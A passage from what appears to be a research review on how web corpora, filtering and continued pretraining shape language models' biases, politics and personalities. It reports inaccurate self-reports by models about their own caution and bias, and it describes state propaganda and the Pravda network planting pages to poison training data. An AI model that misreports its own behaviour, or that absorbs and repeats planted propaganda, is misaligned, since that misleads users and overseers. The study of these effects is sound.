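Whether the models gave in to the user depended almost entirely on what was already in the conversation. But in the implicit bias task, where a model pairs names from social groups with good or bad words, the models' behaviour hardly changed between versions. The more firmly a model stated in its self-report that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. The consistency of the pairings is good evidence of a stable bias, measured against equal treatment of the groups. This bias resembles the associations that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found in word vectors trained on web text.

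Human questionnaires may have the wrong categories for chatbots, but self-reports matched behaviour poorly even on a questionnaire written for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, all with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the self-reports. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more cautious than average.

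These results are evidence against the reliability of self-report, but they are fairly good evidence that dispositions exist. Human raters and model judges, working separately, agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved (0.51 on average), most of all on caution. The models therefore differed in ways that outsiders could see but the questionnaire did not capture. Concluding from a failed questionnaire that a model has no dispositions is the same mistake as taking its score at face value.

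Model judges' ratings also need to be checked against human ratings. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. Researchers who relied on model judges alone would have wrongly concluded that this part of the questionnaire was a success.

### The case for questionnaires

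*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of the scores. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics, in 1,250 variations that combined short biographies ("My favorite holiday is Halloween") with different instructions. They checked whether answers to items for the same trait agreed, whether extraversion scores on one questionnaire matched extraversion scores on the other better than they matched agreeableness scores, and whether the scores correlated with the 11 tests as they do in people. Larger, instruction-tuned models did best.

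Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, each in its default state, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues compared many prompted characters within each model. Both results can be right, because a model may play an outgoing character consistently through two questionnaires and still have no clear extraversion of its own. The defence therefore fits the learned-characters view quite well, but gives little reason to treat the default score as a trait. Most of its checks also compare one questionnaire with another.

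Serapio-García and colleagues did test one behaviour outside questionnaires, and found that prompting a model to have a certain personality also changed the social media posts it wrote. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports on another study, in which agreeableness was the main trait that made three models more cooperative. These findings conflict with the weak effect of agreeable personas in Han and colleagues' experiment. A personality prompt may work best on behaviour that it almost describes, as an instruction to be agreeable almost describes cooperating. The findings concern traits that researchers asked for, not ones a model already had.

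### Which findings survive

The criticism most weakens personality profiles based on one questionnaire in one format, and rankings of models by such scores. Comparisons with human averages are almost as vulnerable, because the answers of both people and models may be skewed towards looking good, to different degrees. The criticism applies less to findings about a model's broad political direction than to its exact position on a chart, and least to findings about repeated behaviour, such as the stereotyped pairings.

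Experiments that compare a model before and after a change in its training text have an advantage, because any answering habit that stays the same drops out of the comparison. But training can change the habit as well. On forward items alone, the average answer changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{trait} + \Delta\,\text{habit},$$

and nothing in the score separates the two. With equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the second term cancels. The point matters for experiments that use the Machine Personality Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire, to test models after continued pretraining. Steering with persona vectors can provide evidence of another kind, provided researchers measure what the model then writes and not only how it describes itself.

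Researchers who claim that a model inherited a trait should therefore test it with questionnaire items in several wordings, including some where agreement indicates the trait and some where agreement indicates its opposite. They should also include at least one measure of how the model behaves when it isn't asked to describe itself. If other models judge that behaviour, the researchers should check a sample of the judgements against human ones. They should limit the claim to the languages and settings they tested. A study that uses only questionnaire scores may show that certain texts change how a model describes itself, but it doesn't show that they change how the model treats people.

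## Whose writing reaches the corpus after selection and cleaning

To trace a model's disposition to the people who write on the web, we need to know whose writing the model learned from. Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. For OLMo 3, under 4% of the documents remained after filtering by rules and removing duplicates. The remaining documents are not a fair sample of the crawl, because several steps remove some kinds of writing much more often than others.

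### What an unequal pass rate does

Suppose a group writes a share $s$ of the pages, and a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of its pages and a fraction $b$ of everyone else's. The group's share of the kept pages is

$$s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b},$$

where the denominator is the overall pass rate. A group that writes 20% of the pages and has a pass rate of 10%, against 40% for the rest, ends up with 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.32), or about 6%.

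The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Only the ratio of the pass rates matters, so rates of 1% and 4% would have had the same effect. The ratios of successive filters multiply, so a second filter with the same rates would cut the group from 6% to 1.5%. The drop would be smaller if both filters removed pages for the same reason, because the first would already have removed most of the pages that the second would. The formula also applies to a manner of writing, such as sarcasm.

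### The crawl and the language check

Most of the web that Common Crawl collects is neither journalism nor social media. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from crawls between 2019 and August 2026. In the latest crawl, 70.5% of the pages with enough text to use came from domains outside the best-connected 1%, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Governments also influence what text is available to crawl, for example through state media in Chinese web text.

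Rich English-speaking countries dominate the English pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus made from the April 2019 crawl. Of 175,000 sampled pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 34 and Nigeria 0.3, though both have many millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to authorship, because a Nigerian business may rent an American server.

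A program then estimates the probability that each page is in English. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), this step removed about half the documents. It also removes some pages that are in English. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters, including four language checkers, on another page from the same site. When they discarded the lowest-scoring pages, one language checker was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. All four gave Asian pages the lowest scores, even after the researchers allowed for topic and length.

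Some of these pages contained foreign names that the program mistook for another language, and others were in two languages. The problem with bilingual pages could affect a lot of text, since Visokay and colleagues found that 25% of usable pages combine English with another language. The full losses are probably larger, because every page in the AboutMe study had already passed a lenient English check.

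### Banned sites and banned words

Many developers block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses, taken from a collection that schools use to control internet access. The list includes some social networks because their users may post adult material. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports using the same collection and also blocking all of 5ch.net, a large anonymous message board, which removes the board's way of talking along with its offensive posts.

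C4 excluded every page that contained a word from a banned list. The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene completions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora: A Case Study on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus" reports how C4's word blocklist affected different dialects, which were identified with a classifier built from tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

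The word list's pass rates were 58% for African American English and 94% for White-aligned English, a ratio of 0.62, so by the pass-rate formula, African American English's share must have been about 0.11% before the list was applied. The list's effects were very uneven, but the dialect was already rare, so the list isn't the main reason it is so rare in C4.

Word lists also remove text about certain groups, no matter who wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students who judged 500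 sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' errors, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Punctuation and duplicates

Layout rules can select for a manner of writing, whatever a page's topic. C4's filters dropped every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), that rule alone removes about 30% of the text. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, uses a milder version that drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Another of its rules drops pages made up mostly of very short lines. Menus and product lists fail these tests, but chat logs, poems and threads of one-line jokes might fail them too.

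Deduplication affects how many times an author's text appears in the corpus. Text repeated on many sites, such as a press release, loses most of its copies. Pages that stay online for years may keep more of theirs, depending on the procedure. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each of 96 crawls but not between them, so an unchanged page can appear once for every crawl that fetched it. When they removed duplicates across all the crawls, the text left over from an old crawl was worse. Deduplicating only within crawls presumably gives extra weight to people and institutions that keep their pages online, though this is inferred from the procedure, not measured.

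### Filters that learned from Wikipedia, books and news

The next step is usually a quality filter. Older filters use a classifier trained to tell a set of good examples from random web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suit this comparison because they cover similar subjects everywhere and each school's postcode can be linked to census data. For 968 of the schools, the researchers related the average score (from 0 to 1) to the school's size and surroundings.

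Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, but they add up. Doubling local home values raised the score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the proportion of adults with degrees. By the researchers' estimates, a school in a wholly rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs \$150,000 would score about 11 points below a similar school in a wholly urban county where those figures are 60% and \$600,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so where a student lives is a poor guide to how any one newspaper will score.

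The topic and style of students' articles mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, after adjusting for topic and length. This penalty is small, but it affects writing in which people talk about themselves or address a reader, where personality is likely to show.

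The scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news sources scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern for occupations. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages with the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38% of pages by news correspondents. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma", twice the average.

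But all ten filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. Nearly all the filters showed the same pattern among sites on the same topic, probably because organisations' pages are shorter and more repetitive. Topic had a stronger effect than region or type of owner on most quality scores.

### Filters that learned from explanations

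Newer filters are trained on different examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) describes a classifier trained on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web text. The good half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-made instructions and answers for training assistants, and from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and readers vote on the answers. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good half.

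The researchers chose these examples because models trained on the resulting corpus did better on tests, scoring 41.0 on a set of 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia provided the good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good half consists mostly of instructions and question-and-answer text. Nobody was trying to give the model a character, but a page can resemble that text in manner as well as content.

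A filter this strict can greatly change the proportions of different kinds of writing. If patient explanations made up 5% of the pool and 60% of them passed, they would make up 30% of a corpus that kept one page in ten. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained in the same way gave some well-written, informative pages a zero probability of being good. It suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality because the random web pages used as bad examples include plenty of news. The older filters favoured news, so the chances of a reporter's writing reaching the corpus depend heavily on which filter a developer picks.

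DCLM's classifier is also used to filter other corpora, though not always as strictly. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier for educational value. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses an adapted version with an extremely low threshold, which should remove little besides noise.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Llama 3 scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. The developers trained a smaller classifier to predict those scores and kept pages that it scored at least 3. This cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Pages about education and history came to make up a larger share of the text, and pages about business, entertainment and travel a smaller one.

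Under the scoring instructions, a page earns its fourth point partly for "a clear and consistent writing style". *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses these instructions for other languages with almost no changes, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses them for German. An American idea of a good school text may therefore influence which German or Japanese pages a model learns from.

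To test how much style affects selection, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across this and two similar classifiers, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The average score rose in each of 26 subject areas. The automatic rewriting may sometimes have improved the content as well, but the results are good evidence that two authors with the same knowledge can have different chances of being included.

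These filters probably make a corpus more like an assistant before any post-training. The evidence is strongest for DCLM, whose examples of good text include text written to train assistants. It is weaker for FineWeb-Edu, because textbook prose is clear but doesn't contain offers of help. Both filters select a manner that real people already had, and filtering lets a small number of patient explainers on Reddit stand in for a much larger and less patient population. If a base model turns out to be helpful and even-tempered, it may have inherited those traits from the web writers whom the developer's choice of examples selected.

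### What is left of a dialect

African American Language shows the combined effect of several of these steps. It is a variety of English with its own grammar, which many African Americans use. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched for it in 12 open corpora with the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used.

| Corpus | Main selection | Documents labelled African American Language |
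|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Few filters | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word list | Layout and language rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | The same, plus the word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Layout and language rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM | Resemblance to explanations and assistant text | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational score | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so the last row can be compared directly with FineWeb's. By the pass-rate formula, pages with this label passed the educational filter at about a thirtieth of the average rate. But even the lightly filtered corpus has very little of the dialect. People use it in speech and on social media far more than on web pages, so the crawl collected little of it before any filtering.

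Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language and in mainstream white American English. Thirteen were more likely to keep the mainstream texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, which is surprising because one would expect an encyclopedia to favour formal English.

The labels are rough. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The shares in the table are therefore better for comparing corpora than for estimating how many African American authors each one includes, also because many African Americans write web pages in mainstream English.

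Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the documents that the classifier had labelled as African American Language shared wording with hip hop lyrics. If models learn characters from their corpus, a model trained on this text would learn to portray a speaker of the dialect partly from advertisers and song lyrics, and increasing the share of the same material would not correct that.

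### Mixing weights

Finally, developers decide how much to use from each source. Repeating a source three times has the same effect as a pass rate of 300%, so the formula still applies. According to Dodge and colleagues, GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl and 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a public copy of that Reddit-linked collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites provided 75% of the documents, with British and American news outlets at the top. The writers were mostly professionals, but the Reddit users who selected their work were young and fairly liberal. In a 2016 survey that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

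Hand-picked sources like these matter less in some recent corpora. DCLM's developers found that adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to their filtered web pages made the models slightly worse, though adding them helped when the pages were less strictly filtered. When a corpus is made up of web pages, the classifier that filters them has more influence over whose writing is included. Some developers, including OLMo 3's, use the classifier's scores first to drop pages and then to decide how often to repeat the rest.

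### Pages that models wrote

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of usable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They used two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before chatbots were common. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A page counts even if a model only revised it, so the estimate does not mean that models wrote a quarter of the web's words.

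AI writing has spread most where private individuals and small firms publish. The AI-written share is 27.5% among the least connected sites, 11.6% among the most connected, and about 6% on American university and government sites. For pages only in English it is 32.8%, nearly twice the figure for pages with no English. A model trained on the newest crawls will therefore learn less from the writing of individuals and small-business owners and more from chatbot text.

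Quality filters could increase this share further. If model-written pages were twice as likely to pass as other pages, the 24% would become 39%. This could happen unintentionally, because a filter that selects clear explanations in the style of an assistant is likely to keep many pages that assistants wrote. The two-to-one ratio is only an illustration, however, and a filter that removes repetitive marketing text could lower the share.

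Existing corpora contain less of this material because they draw on older crawls. OLMo 3's corpus covers crawls from 2013 until just before January 2025, when the growth rates imply a share of about 11%. Most of the text such models were trained on still comes from the human web.

### From the corpus to the finished model

There is solid evidence that filters change who and what a corpus represents. The evidence that this changes a model's dispositions is much thinner and mostly indirect.

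Dodge and colleagues tested whether bias in C4 matched bias in a model whose training included it. When the model had to choose between people of two ethnicities in questions such as "Who was a bad driver?", it favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, so a different choice of sources would have changed the text. The researchers say they did not show a causal link between the text and the model's bias, so it is unclear whether the model would have changed too.

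The FineWeb team's comparison is closer to an experiment. They trained models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, then measured how well each predicted various kinds of text. The FineWeb model was better at predicting tweets in African American English, Reddit threads and posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. The filter changed which people the models could imitate well, which is relevant to the learned-characters view. But the comparison did not measure how either model treats people, and a model that predicts 4chan threads poorly is not necessarily polite.

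Ceron and colleagues found that the corpora they compared had similar political stances, so they suggest that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. This is a reasonable reading, but the corpora are all mostly English, and comparing them would not reveal a bias that their filters share.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. All the models also received extra text portraying AI favourably. Filtering made little difference to their scores for the Big Five or for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. However, the filter was not designed to change which people the corpus represented, and the extra text may have hidden any effect of filtering alone.

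Researchers could help show, at fairly low cost, whether the educational filter makes a model kinder or merely more formal. FineWeb's developers have released the models from their comparisons, including pairs that differ in little except the filter. Researchers could have both models in a pair continue the same few thousand arguments, requests for advice and apologies, and ask people to rate the continuations for hostility and warmth. These models are too small to answer questionnaires reliably, but they can continue a conversation. If the filter has either effect, it should be visible before anyone trains the model to be an assistant.

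## Experiments that change the training text and measure the model

The correlation that Ceron and colleagues found does not show whether training text causes a model's politics. To test whether text shapes a model's dispositions, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and measure the model again.

The results then depend on what the changed model is compared with. Suppose a model scores $m_0$ on a trait before extra training, $m_A$ after training on the text under study, and $m_C$ after the same amount of training on some control text. Then

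$$m_A - m_0 = (m_A - m_C) + (m_C - m_0).$$

The first bracket is the effect of that particular text, and the second is the effect of further training on any text, which can be large. A study without a control text measures only the left-hand side, so it attributes both effects to the text.

### Ways to vary the text

The cleanest experiment is to train two models from scratch on corpora that differ in one respect. But pretraining a modern model takes trillions of tokens, so researchers mostly do this on a very small scale. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) describes word vectors trained from scratch on a liberal and a conservative corpus of about 69 million tokens each, including partisan news and political podcasts. The two corpora contain equal amounts of news from each year, and the comparison averages over several random starts to reduce the influence of chance. However, word vectors can't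 generate text, so they can be used to measure associations between words but not dispositions.

Repeating only the last part of pretraining with altered text takes less compute than repeating all of it. Continued pretraining, which starts from a finished model, takes even less. The control text can then be very close to the text under study. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a comparison of models fine-tuned on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI. The comparison uses only the 52,304 articles that exist in both, so the two sets of training text cover the same subjects and differ only in how they treat them.

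The last design needs no training. Researchers ask one model the same question in two languages and compare the answers, since people in different countries write the web's Chinese, Polish and Hindi text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues with five prompting techniques. Changing the language was particularly effective at shifting stances, which the paper says suggests that pretraining data plays a key role. That is plausible, but fine-tuning data also differs between languages, and translation may slightly change a question's meaning. The comparison is much more persuasive when an experiment has shown that text in one language can cause such a difference.

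### Swapped pronouns and partisan news

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first such experiments within pretraining. Pythia is a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took saved intermediate versions of the models, changed most masculine pronouns in the remaining training text to feminine ones, and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training (about 21 or 63 billion tokens). The retrained models showed less gender bias on a benchmark, and the effect was larger in larger models.

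The order of the text and the settings stayed the same, so the pronouns must have caused the change. It is less clear what the models learned, because text full of "she" makes "she" more likely everywhere, including after "carpenter". A model could therefore look less stereotyped and still associate men with carpentry more than with nursing.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used text that expressed its writers' own opinions. After removing posts that a classifier had labelled as hate speech, they continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. For each of left, centre and right, there was one corpus from news sites and one from Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or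 authoritarian). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so the researchers had it complete "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper was RoBERTa's on social issues, from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On social issues, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points and news by 0.64. On economic issues, news moved it more, by an average of 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Training on more partisan text, or for more passes, did not push the model to the extremes.

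These average shifts are small for this test. Röttger and colleagues moved GPT-3.5's score by 1.7 points on the economic scale just by rewording the opening question. The direction of the shifts is therefore better evidence than their size.

Feng and colleagues also tested the models beyond the questionnaire by training them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions trained on left-leaning text scored about 90 at detecting hate speech against Black people, and those trained on right-leaning text scored 88 to 89. The right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate speech against white people. On misinformation, the versions trained on one side's text were stricter with the other side's media. These gaps are mostly small, but they appeared in tasks that didn't require the models to give an opinion.

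### Chinese state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most complete case in *State media control influences large language models*, using six studies to trace text from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. No single study proves the whole connection, so the argument depends on how well each one addresses the explanations the others leave open.

#### Does the text reach the corpus?

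The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents on how similar their five-word sequences were, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions), and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. In a sample of pairs just above that threshold, two assistants judged that 86% and 95% involved copying.

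About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text on any site but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

The matches were concentrated in political text. Between 3% and 24% of the documents that mentioned particular leaders and institutions matched, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of this text in the corpus.

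This shows that state text is common enough in web corpora to matter, but not whether commercial developers filter it out.

#### Have commercial models seen it?

For the second study, the researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases common in the rest of Chinese CulturaX.

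To check whether the state phrases were so formulaic that anyone could finish them, Waight and colleagues counted how many different ways each opening continued in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state phrases had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The models had very probably seen this text in training, but a model can memorise a slogan without adopting its politics.

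#### Does it change the answers?

The third study is the experiment. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, on three corpora:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX without detectable state text, matched by length

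The researchers trained each version on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They then fine-tuned every version on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. If the training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the new answer half the time.

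After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won nearly 80% of the time. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

All three corpora made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Some of the shift came from training on Chinese text in general, so only the difference between the corpora measures what the scripts added. Even that difference may partly reflect subject matter, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics". A win rate also counts a slightly warmer sentence the same as a complete reversal, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as well. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

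The model's answers about other countries changed much less, so a general shift toward positive answers is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, then Korean, which both share written tokens with Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so later training in the same language can weaken what the model learned from the earlier text.

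The experiment is evidence against the strongest form of the later-training view, because the versions still differed in their politics after the same fine-tuning. But commercial developers do much more post-training than the experiment used.

#### Do commercial chatbots show the same pattern?

If commercial models had learned from state text in this way, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages. The researchers translated the answers into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was originally Chinese. On questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure averaged 52.8%, close to chance, so answers in Chinese are not more positive about everything.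 They were still clearly more favourable on some of these other questions and clearly less favourable on others.

With a model as judge, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. It was 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. In both families, the larger model showed a larger gap between the languages. In Chinese, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

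The fifth study repeated the comparison with 952 questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The pattern held, so the wording of the researchers' own questions had not caused it.

Neither audit can separate the effect of state media from that of ordinary Chinese writers, who may also be more favourable to their own country. The experiment suggests that both contribute, since ordinary web pages also shifted Llama's answers. Separating the two effects completely may be impossible, because censorship removes critical pages from the ordinary web.

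#### Is China a special case?

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language were, compared with those in English. For countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

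The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese in place of English. It did not appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the languages of countries without a free press don't produce flattering answers about governments in general. The result is still a correlation, and these countries differ from Denmark in many other ways, including how much web text exists in their languages.

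The models in these audits are now old, but the researchers repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons with the newest models available at publication and got the same results. The six studies are strong evidence that state-controlled text influences how chatbots answer questions about politics. They don't establish how much of the gap between languages is due to that text.

### Text planted for crawlers

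Chinese newspapers presumably print scripted articles to influence their readers, and any effect on language models may be accidental. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI to help them publish in bulk, appears to target the models deliberately. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes the network as almost certainly intended to shape language models' answers.

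Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site lists its pages in a directory for crawlers, which makes them easy to crawl. But 40,000 pages are only about 0.002% of a monthly crawl of two billion pages. State text's share of Chinese CulturaX is hundreds of times larger. The network's pages could matter more on narrow subjects that few other people write about.

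DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before most of them existed. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. When given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that site.

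Crawled text therefore doesn't always end up in a model, and crawlers don't even capture the text of some operations. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a program. Common Crawl doesn't run such programs, so it saved those pages without their text.

The audit measured what was in the archive and what a model could reproduce from it, but not how a model would answer questions about Ukraine. It therefore doesn't support DFRLab's conclusion that Pravda's pages will almost certainly skew future models, or its claim that only full retraining can remove harmful text once a model has been trained on it. Chinese-language fine-tuning weakened the slant in Llama 2, which is some evidence that full retraining is not the only remedy.

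### Eleven corpora and the Big Five

The experiments above all concern stances or stereotypes, but Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) tried to change personality in *Experiences Build Characters*. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B, a base model, on eleven mixtures from the Pile, a public collection that keeps text from different sources separate. Each model received 68,551,839 tokens, the size of the smallest source, a set of classic books from Project Gutenberg. They named each model after a character, such as Legal Analyst for the one trained on American court documents. They gave all the models a 1,000-item version of the Machine Personality Inventory, which scores each of the Big Five traits from 1 to 5.

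The last two columns describe the text. "Commands" is the share of sentences that give an instruction, and "vocabulary" is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Model and text | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. | Commands | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before training | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 | – | – |
| Literary Classicist (classic books) | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 | 2.4% | 0.073 |
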